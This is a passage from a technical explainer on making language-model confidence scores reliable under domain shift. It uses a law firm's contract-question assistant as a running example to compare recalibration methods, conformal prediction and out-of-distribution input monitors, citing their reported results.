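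On arithmetic the order was reversed, and the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the held-out arithmetic was much closer to the training questions. The test set consisted of multiplication by a single-digit number, and the training set included multiplication by larger numbers and easy addition and subtraction.

To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues gave the models trained on arithmetic questions from the other datasets. They subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a positive difference means confidence follows accuracy more closely. The difference averaged 0.23 on arithmetic and −0.14 on MMLU-Pro and medicine, so these models' confidence followed accuracy more closely on familiar questions and consistency more closely on unfamiliar ones. For models trained on MMLU-Pro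 or medicine, confidence followed consistency more closely on every test, with an average difference of −0.13.

The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The farther a question was from the training questions, the closer the confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance may not be the cause, since near and distant questions may also differ in other ways.

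Yax and colleagues think the two signals have different origins. Consistency depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it exists for every question, even on new subjects. The model can learn its accuracy only from questions with known answers, topic by topic. In line with this, the models began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy.

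### A question the model always gets wrong

Suppose a model is asked how long a party has to sue for breach of an ordinary contract in England. The options are 3, 4, 6 and 12 years, and the right answer is 6. The model gives 4 years, the usual American period for sales of goods, a probability of 97%, and each of the others 1%. The table compares this question with one on which the model gives the right answer 97% and one on which it gives every option the same probability.

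| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right answer | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each answer | 0.25 | 0 |

For the English contract question, a confidence that follows accuracy would be about 1%, and one that follows consistency would be 88%. Asking the model 20 times wouldn't expose the mistake, since it would answer "4 years" about 19 times. Steyvers and colleagues' method would set the training target to the model's average accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement. The mistake would lower that average slightly, but this question would get the same target as one the model reliably answers correctly.

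A confidence based only on consistency can still be calibrated on average. Suppose 80% of the questions with a consistency of 0.88 are like the first row and 20% are like the second. Average accuracy is then $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$, so a confidence of 78% on all of them gives an ECE of almost 0. If half of such questions in English contract law are like the second row, where the model consistently picks a wrong answer, average accuracy there drops to 49%. Consistency is unchanged, so the confidence stays at 78%, which is 29 points too high.

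### How this fits with successful transfer

The successful transfers fit this account, because a model that is overconfident everywhere can improve a lot by lowering all its confidences. For example, the ECE of the 7B model trained with CALIBER fell from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.58, so it became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. CoCal's AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions was similar to the 0.739 that Ni and colleagues got by simply measuring agreement between repeated answers. Agreement had an ECE of 0.322, so CoCal mainly made the level of confidence more accurate.

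Discrimination did improve in some transfer tests. CALIBER raised the 30B model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.597 to 0.857. The model may have learned to recognise its consistent mistakes, or it may have learned to report how consistent its answers are, which could also raise AUROC. To tell which, researchers would have to separately examine the questions where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

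The findings of Yax and colleagues may not apply to all models. They tested small models, compressed to save memory, on multiple-choice questions, and measured confidence before the model answered. A larger model that reasons step by step might detect a contradiction in its work and lower its confidence. CALIBER's 7B model shows some sign of this. On the factual tests, its average confidence rose 5.0 points from before reasoning to after answering when the answer was right, and fell 3.6 points when it was wrong.

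Consistency remains a useful guide in a new domain if the model usually knows the material, because most of its consistent answers will then be right. It is least useful in domains where the model is weak. On the specialist medical questions that She et al. studied, output consistency was barely better than chance. If the law firm wants the model to be less confident about mistakes like the one on English time limits, the training set should include questions on English contract law with known answers. Such questions would also let the firm correct the model's overall level of confidence after training.

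## Correcting confidence after training, domain by domain

A firm with labelled contract questions can also leave its model unchanged and correct the confidence scores it produces, which is called *recalibration*. This changes the confidence the application reports but not the model's answers, and it takes far less computing than further training. However, a correction that works in one domain can make confidence less reliable in another.

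### Temperature scaling

A model that chooses among options first computes a score for each one, its *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$ before this conversion, so the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The sampling temperature mentioned earlier works by the same division, but here $T$ affects only the reported confidence, not the text the model generates.

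With two options, the confidence depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1, and the confidence drops to 73%.

The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled questions the model did not train on. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second. On the image set CIFAR-100, correcting with $T$ cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of parameters raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small labelled set. These tests all assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

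A confidence that the model states as a number has no logits behind it, but the developer can convert the number $c$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and correct those. *Platt scaling* does this with two parameters:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The shift $b$ is useful when a model does very badly. Temperature scaling alone can lower a stated confidence of 80% no further than 50%, which is still too high if the answers are right 35% of the time.

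### Using a temperature in the wrong domain

Suppose a model gives 88% confidence to all its answers on contracts and tax, but gets 73% of the contract answers and 88% of the tax answers right. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 73%, which is correct for contracts but 15 points too low for tax, where it raises the average log loss from 0.365 to 0.432 nats. A single temperature fitted to an equal mixture of both is about 1.4. It gives every answer a confidence of 81%, about 7.5 points too high on contracts and 7.5 too low on tax.

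*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, because each dataset needs its own temperature.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested how temperatures fitted on chest X-rays from one hospital system performed on X-rays from another. They trained two networks on the first system's images to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung, and fitted a separate temperature for each network and condition. All four temperatures were below 1 (0.74 to 0.82), so they raised confidence. On the second system's images, expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, but average confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for example from 72% to 76%.

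That rise was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The lack of clear benefit from the correction at the new hospital is more informative. One network's ECE for fluid around the lung was 0.181 both before and after the correction. However, the researchers had only 202 images for fitting, so the temperatures may have been imprecise even for the first hospital.

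Other corrections have transferred well. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling on one of three question sets (MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading questions of SQuAD 2.0) and applied it to the other two. Their system rewrites each answer with hedging words that match the corrected confidence, and three language models then rate how confident the new wording sounds. With output consistency as the original confidence, a variant of ECE fell by 30% to 62% on the other sets, averaged over five models, compared with 45% to 59% when the researchers fitted and tested on the same set.

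Yeh and colleagues found that a correction from another set sometimes works better than one from the set itself. This happens when the model errs in the same direction on both sets, but more consistently on the other one. Using another set's correction is riskiest when the errors on the two sets go in opposite directions, as they did on the clinical and contract questions in the first section.

### Predicting a temperature for each input

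A developer could fit one temperature per domain, but the application would then have to know which domain each new question belongs to. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, get around this by predicting the temperature from the input:

1. They fit a temperature $T_k$ for each domain $k$, using labelled examples from that domain.
2. They run the model on the same examples and save its features $\phi(x)$, the activations just before the output layer.
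3. They fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features, choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimise $\sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\phi(x_{ik})\cdot\theta - T_k\bigr)^2$.
4. For a new input $x$, they use the temperature $\phi(x)\cdot\theta$.

In the example above, contract questions would get temperatures near 2, and tax questions near 1. A question about a tax clause in a contract might get 1.5, which gives a confidence of 79%.

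The researchers tested this on three image datasets, in domains they had not used for fitting. For one dataset, microscope images of cells, they fitted on four laboratory experiments and tested on 14 others. The average ECE of a ResNeXt-50 network on the new experiments was 20.7% without correction, 11.8% with a single temperature and 5.1% with predicted temperatures. On photographs of landmarks, predicted temperatures lowered ECE by at most one percentage point compared with a single temperature. In all three datasets, predicted temperatures beat a single temperature in more than half of the new domains and did slightly worse in the rest.

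Yu and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in a new domain, which is tighter when that domain resembles a mixture of the known ones. A firm that has fitted temperatures for English and American contracts could therefore hope for good results on Australian contracts, but has little reason to expect them on chemistry. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so the method's value for language models is less certain.

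### Multicalibration

Domains can overlap. A question about a contract for a clinical trial concerns both medicine and contracts, and the firm may also want reliable confidence for each country's law. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and proved that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

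The section on broad training data used a simplified condition, in which errors only had to average out over a whole group. The full condition applies at each confidence value $v$ separately. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define the error of a predictor $f$ in a group $g$ as

$$K(f,g) = \sum_v \Pr[f = v \mid g]\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f = v, g\,]\bigr)^2$$

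and require $K(f,g) \le \alpha/\mu(g)$, where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of the data. Rare groups again get a weaker guarantee.

A simple algorithm can adjust the confidence scores to meet this condition. It finds the combination of group and confidence value with the largest squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by its share of the data. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group meets the condition. In the first section's example, lowering confidence in the contract answers from 80% to 65% cuts the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149, and raising confidence in the clinical answers to 95% cuts it to 0.138. When groups overlap, an adjustment for one can partly undo an adjustment for another. But every adjustment lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of scores.

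Patching doesn't reveal errors that cancel within a listed group. Fedorova and colleagues multicalibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible options in its written reasoning, only 50.0% of its answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the others, at almost the same confidence. This resembles the hidden regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found, except that here the group can be identified by reading the model's reasoning.

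The researchers therefore had a language model label such properties and added them to the list of groups. Compared with using topics alone, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets. Groups based only on reasoning also improved calibration across topics, even though the algorithm never saw the topic labels. A firm might therefore benefit from multicalibration before it has decided how to divide its questions into domains.

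*MCGrad* (2025) lists practical obstacles to multicalibration. Developers have to define the groups, the original algorithm slows down as the number of groups grows, and the corrections can overfit and harm a model. Its proposed method improved ECE for 86.0% of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform.

### Recalibration from agreement between two answers

All of these corrections require questions with known answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between samples instead. Their method, BASC, has four steps:

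1. The model answers each unlabelled question twice, and the developer records a 1 if the answers agree and a 0 if they don't.
2. The first answer gets a preliminary score, such as its average token probability.
3. The developer fits a step function from scores to agreement that never decreases, a technique known as isotonic regression.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the step function converts the answer's score into a confidence.

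Two answers per question are enough. One pair reveals little about a single question, but among many answers with similar scores, the share of agreeing pairs estimates their average output consistency. Another version of BASC trains a probe to predict agreement from the model's activations and uses the probe's output as the preliminary score.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted BASC on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on problems in other languages, then did the same across two mathematics sets and across three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives the average ECE after each kind of shift.

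| Confidence | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a probe | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

BASC with a probe had a lower ECE than raw token probability under all three shifts, though only slightly on mathematics. Correcting token probability directly raised the ECE on mathematics, apparently because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the two mathematics sets, so a step function fitted to one doesn't fit the other. The method in the last row needs 100 samples for every new question, which is too many for most applications.

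Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence approaches output consistency as the number of calibration questions grows. The proof doesn't cover accuracy, and it no longer holds after a shift. A consistent mistake, like the earlier one on English time limits, would therefore raise BASC's confidence. BASC also lacks the step in which Steyvers and colleagues used labelled answers to convert agreement into accuracy.

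### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers instead of a corrected confidence score. The set contains the right answer with a probability the developer chooses, such as 80%. If it contains one answer, the application can use it, and if it contains several, a lawyer can choose among them.

The developer scores calibration questions with known answers, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose nine questions have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The score of a new question from the same domain is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth score, 0.8. The answer set therefore includes every option with a score of up to 0.8, meaning a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives four options probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the set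 contains the first two. Some monitors for changed conditions also use this ranking idea.

This reasoning fails if the new question comes from a different distribution. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019. Each calibration question gets a weight

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such a question is in the new domain than in the calibration data. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the smallest score $s$ for which

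$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le s} r_i}{\sum_j r_j + r_{\text{new}}} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of calibration question $i$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new question. Suppose the new question and the three highest-scoring calibration questions are of a kind twice as common in the new domain, so each has a weight of 2. The nine calibration weights add up to 12, and the new question brings the total to 14. Scores up to 0.8 account for 10/14 of the total, or 71%, which is too little. Scores up to 0.9 account for 12/14, or 86%, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and the option with 15% probability joins the set.

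If the new question had a weight of 4, all nine scores together would account for only 12/16, or 75%, of the total weight. No threshold would be high enough, so the set would have to include every option. It would be certain to contain the right answer, but it wouldn't help the lawyer narrow the options down.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Sets that contain the correct answer for 80% of a firm's questions could contain it for 95% of the clinical ones and 65% of the contract ones, just as pooled ECE can be 0 while the model is miscalibrated in both domains.

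### Reweighting for language models

Nobody knows how common a given question is in each domain, so developers have to estimate the weights. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small language model first converts each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then learns to distinguish the calibration questions from a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain. If it gives a calibration question a probability $p$ of coming from the new domain, the weight is

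$$\hat{r} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{cal}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

where $n_{\text{cal}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of questions from each domain. The researchers also replace $r_{\text{new}}$ with the largest calibration weight, so that one unusual question can't force the set to include every option.

One study tested conformal prediction on 16 open models, mostly older ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, by calibrating on one MMLU subject and testing on another. It covered all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, using questions with six options and a target coverage of 90%. With the standard method, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models but made the prediction sets moderately larger. Coverage rose most on the pairs that had fallen furthest short and hardly changed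 on those that already met the target.

These results show that reweighting helps, but they don't establish 90% coverage for any particular subject. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage that depends on how much the scores differ between the two domains. A developer can't measure that difference without labelled answers from the new domain.

### Costs and limits

The methods differ in the data they require and in what an application must know about each new question.

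| Method | Data for fitting | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Labelled questions from the expected mixture | Nothing, if the mixture stays the same |
| One temperature per domain | Labelled questions from every domain | Its domain |
| Multi-domain scaling | Labelled questions from several domains, sorted by domain | The model's features |
| Multicalibration | Labelled questions from every group | Its groups |
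| Agreement (BASC) | Unlabelled questions like those in use | A score for the answer |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | Labelled questions from one domain and unlabelled ones from the new domain | Probabilities for the options |

Labeling is the main expense. To estimate an accuracy of around 65% to within 5 points, with 95% certainty, a firm needs to label about 350 questions, which takes 29 hours at five minutes each. Multicalibration with ten confidence levels requires roughly that many at each level, or 3,500 per group. Fitting a single temperature requires fewer because every question helps determine the same number.

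Identifying the domain of each question adds another source of error. If software mistakes a tax question for a contract question, it applies a temperature of 2 and turns 88% into 73%. Estimated weights can also be wrong, and uneven weights make the calibration set equivalent to a smaller one. The usual measure of that smaller size is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i r_i)^2 / \sum_i r_i^2$. In the worked example it is $144/18 = 8$, so the nine questions count as eight. If one question had a weight of 20 and the other eight a weight of 1, they would count as fewer than two.

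None of these methods can correct for concept shift without new labels. Suppose Parliament shortened the time limit for contract claims from six years to five. The questions would read as before, so the estimated weights would stay at 1 and the predicted temperatures wouldn't change. Two samples from the model would still agree on six years. The firm would have to relabel its calibration questions and fit the correction again.

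These methods also can't reliably correct confidence on questions unlike any of the calibration data. The patching algorithm leaves a question uncorrected if it belongs to none of the listed groups. In multi-domain scaling, the linear regression could predict an unsuitable temperature for an unfamiliar input, even a negative one. Reweighted conformal prediction in its original form would at least signal the problem by returning every option, because the new question's weight would far exceed the others. The version by Lin and colleagues doesn't give this warning. They expect their sets to grow when all the calibration weights are low, but dividing every weight by 100 also divides the substitute for $r_{\text{new}}$ by 100, so the threshold stays the same. If all the calibration questions are equally irrelevant to a new subject, the method returns the same sets as standard conformal prediction.

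## Monitors that ask whether an input is unfamiliar

The law firm can also add a monitor that flags questions unlike those the firm used to correct the model's confidence. The monitor scores each question for unfamiliarity and sends any that score above a threshold to a lawyer, regardless of the model's confidence. Such monitors usually catch inputs that look very different from familiar ones but miss many that differ only slightly.

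### Five scores for unfamiliarity

In the formulas below, a higher score $u(x)$ means a less familiar input. The simplest score reuses a classifier's confidence. The *maximum softmax probability* is the probability of the most likely class, and the monitor treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar:

$$u_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The monitor stores nothing except its threshold.

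*Energy* uses the same logits but also reflects their overall size:

$$u_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 10 and 8 give a top probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Their energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so an energy monitor rates the second input as less familiar. The monitor again stores only a threshold, and it works only if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits.

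The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the model's features $\phi(x)$, usually the activations just before the output layer, with those of familiar inputs. The monitor stores the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the familiar features and computes

$$u_{\text{Maha}}(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)$$

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second. For a classifier, the monitor usually stores a mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest mean.

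A *nearest-neighbour* monitor stores the features of all its reference inputs and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$u_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Storing individual reference inputs takes more memory than storing a covariance matrix. With 512 features, 10,000 reference inputs require about 5 million numbers, while the matrix requires about 260,000. But comparing a new input with individual reference inputs can detect gaps in the familiar data that distance from a single mean misses. Suppose half of the familiar inputs have a feature value of −5 and the other half 5. A new input at 0 lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, although it is 5 away from every familiar input.

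The last score comes from a *generative model*, which is trained to estimate the probability $p(x)$ of each input $x$. The monitor stores this model and computes $u(x) = -\ln p(x)$. For text, it usually averages the negative log probability over the tokens. The exponential of that average is the *perplexity*.

A developer can set the threshold the same way for all five scores. The developer scores familiar inputs not used to fit the monitor and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below. With 1,000 contract questions, that is about the 950th score in ascending order. This requires no unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor will flag about 5% of familiar questions by design.

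Evaluators do need unfamiliar inputs to measure how well the monitor works. *FPR@95* is the share of these inputs that the monitor accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and a score that ignored the input would get 95%. The firm cannot work out from FPR@95 or AUROC alone how many of its alarms will be right, because that also depends on how often unfamiliar questions arrive.

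### From classifiers to summaries and translations

Most of these scores were originally for classifiers, and a language model that writes summaries has no fixed list of classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted the scores to generated text. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and then gave it other kinds of text. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

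Perplexity did not reveal the change of publisher. The model's summaries of the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so by this measure the CNN and Daily Mail articles appeared more familiar.

The researchers therefore looked at activations. They averaged the activations over all tokens of an article to get one vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from 10,000 BBC articles. They then subtracted the distance from a background collection of general web text:

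$$u_{\text{RMD}}(x) = u_{\text{BBC}}(x) - u_{\text{web}}(x)$$

This *relative Mahalanobis distance* is high only if the article is farther from BBC news than from web text in general. It can also be computed from the activations for the generated summary. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of text from BBC articles.

| Text | Perplexity | Distance, input | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, summary |
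|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Every distance score found the Reddit stories and dialogues easy to detect. For news from other publishers, the background comparison made a large difference.

The results varied more for an English–French translation model. Relative distance on the input had an AUROC of 0.957 for verses from the Koran and 0.840 for medical texts, but only 0.389 for legal texts, on which none of the scores did noticeably better than chance. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why the scores did not identify them as unfamiliar.

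Averaging over tokens can also hide what is unusual about a text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each with two features. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. The paper's method instead learns which tokens to give more weight.

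On a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, this lowered the average FPR@95 over four kinds of text to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method tested. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 99.4% for nearest neighbours. On translation, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the better monitor still accepted about seven in ten unfamiliar sentences. Single sentences probably give a monitor less information than whole articles.

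### Watching a model's activations as it writes

More recent monitors work with general-purpose language models. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, start from the idea that a model's activations have less structure, and look more like random noise, when the input is unfamiliar. Their monitor tests for this while the model is writing:

1. At each new token, it collects activations from several layers and stacks those of the last $N$ tokens into a matrix.
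2. It computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$ and from them the eigenvalues $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N$. A few large eigenvalues mean that the activations vary mainly in a few directions.
3. It summarises the eigenvalues in about 22 numbers, including the largest values, the gaps between them, and how far they are from what pure noise would produce.
4. A small recurrent network reads these numbers token by token and estimates whether the input is unfamiliar.

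The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using general questions from WebQuestions as familiar inputs and legal questions from Eurlex as unfamiliar ones. The best version had AUROCs between 0.855 and 0.958. On LLaMa-7B it reached 0.924, but a simple cosine distance reached 0.920, so the more elaborate method added little there.

The comparison also favours EigenTrack, because its network learned from labelled examples while the simpler scores did not. The comparison shows that the monitor can recognise legal questions after training on them, but not that it would flag a domain absent from its training. Ettori and colleagues say that the models had not seen the Eurlex questions in pretraining, but offer no evidence.

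### Comparing a prompt with known prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest neighbours to look for harmful prompts. Its monitor, T3, doesn't need access to the language model's activations. T3 stores about 40,000 ordinary, safe prompts and uses three embedding models, which place texts with similar meanings close together.

For each stored prompt $x_i$, T3 draws a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. One of its measures counts how many of the $m$ balls contain the new prompt $y$:

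$$\text{Density}(y) = \frac{1}{km} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y \text{ lies in the ball around } x_i\,\bigr]$$

A prompt far from all the stored ones lies in no ball, so its density is 0. T3 computes four such measures with each of three embedding models and fits a statistical model to the 12 resulting values for safe prompts. It then flags any new prompt whose values are unusual under that model.

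On six sets of toxic or hateful text, one version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. When Ganguly and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it also flagged between 2% and 19% of the safe ones. Their paper calls this share FPR@95 too, although it measures false alarms rather than misses. The monitor did much worse on two other sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTails and XSTest, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58. On pairs of chatbot responses that often differed by only a few words, every method was close to chance.

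The safe and harmful texts in the toxicity tests came from different collections, so T3 may have recognised a different style of writing rather than harm. That would weaken the case for using it as a safety filter but matters less for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The most relevant experiment for the law firm used mathematics problems as familiar inputs and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as unfamiliar ones. Nearly all methods, including older ones, separated the two almost perfectly. The firm may therefore need only a simple monitor to detect inputs as unrelated to contracts as recipes. T3 also worked with relatively few reference texts, reaching AUROCs of about 0.9 with 1,000 safe prompts.

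### The case that these monitors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small improvements cannot fix most of these scores. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it favors one known label over the others, but the monitor has to detect whether the input comes from the familiar distribution. A classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input and low confidence to a familiar one.

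A classifier can be unsure about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. After being trained to distinguish cars from trucks, a small network labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

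Distance in the model's features has a related weakness, because a classifier learns features that help with its own task. The researchers trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It did not have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog to do this. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of just 0.537.

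To measure how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. A real monitor has no examples of unfamiliar images to learn from. If even the oracle confuses the two on new images, the features probably don't contain the information needed to separate them. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

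The oracle usually did better than any practical score, so the features often held useful information that the scores didn't use. Selecting the feature directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the model will receive.

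These problems had a large effect. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy and two similar scores. Combining confidence with distance helped on some sets, but not consistently.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on familiar data. On SNLI, which applies the same task to image captions, all four confidence-based scores had an FPR@95 of 0.95 to 0.96, no better than chance. On QNLI, which is made from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's table gives 0.83 to 0.88, but its text gives a higher figure.

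Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. Their disagreement is a common measure of uncertainty caused by too little data, but it shrinks as they train on a larger number of familiar examples. With unlimited familiar data, they would agree almost everywhere, even though some inputs would still be unfamiliar.

### Why the best score depends on data nobody has seen

Modelling the familiar inputs directly may seem to avoid these problems. But a low $p(x)$ only means that an input is rare among familiar ones. The probability that it is new also depends on how common it is among new inputs:

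$$\frac{\Pr(\text{new} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(\text{new})}{\Pr(\text{familiar})}$$

Li and colleagues give an example with a single number per input. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Suppose the monitor is allowed to flag 5% of familiar inputs.

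The likelihood under a perfect model of the familiar data falls equally in both directions from 0, so a monitor based on it with a 5% false alarm rate flags every input above 1.96 or below −1.96. This monitor catches about 52% of the new inputs. A monitor that flags only inputs above 1.645 has the same false alarm rate but catches about 64%. It does better because the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$ equals $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so low values are evidence against an input being new.

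The one-sided monitor works better only because its designer knew where the new inputs would lie. If their mean were −2 instead, the one-sided monitor would catch about 0.01% of them, while the two-sided monitor would still catch 52%. The designer can't decide which monitor to use from a model of the familiar inputs alone, even a perfect one.

The example also helps explain why Ren and colleagues got better results with a background collection. Subtracting the background distance amounts to guessing what new inputs look like. If the guess were exactly right in the example above, the relative distance would be $x^2 - (x-2)^2 = 4x - 4$, which leads to the one-sided monitor. A poor guess can make the monitor worse. On legal texts, the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389, compared with 0.511 for the ordinary distance.

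Experiments with real images are consistent with the example. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a statistical model of familiar image features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting new images. Likelihood can also depend on differences that don't matter. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds would rate every dog as much less familiar than every cat.

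### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

If the best score depends on the new data, a developer could supply some examples. In *outlier exposure*, the classifier trains on a second dataset of outliers and learns to give all $K$ classes equal probability on them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(k \mid x)\Bigr]$$

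The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and it improved detection of most kinds of new image but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training.

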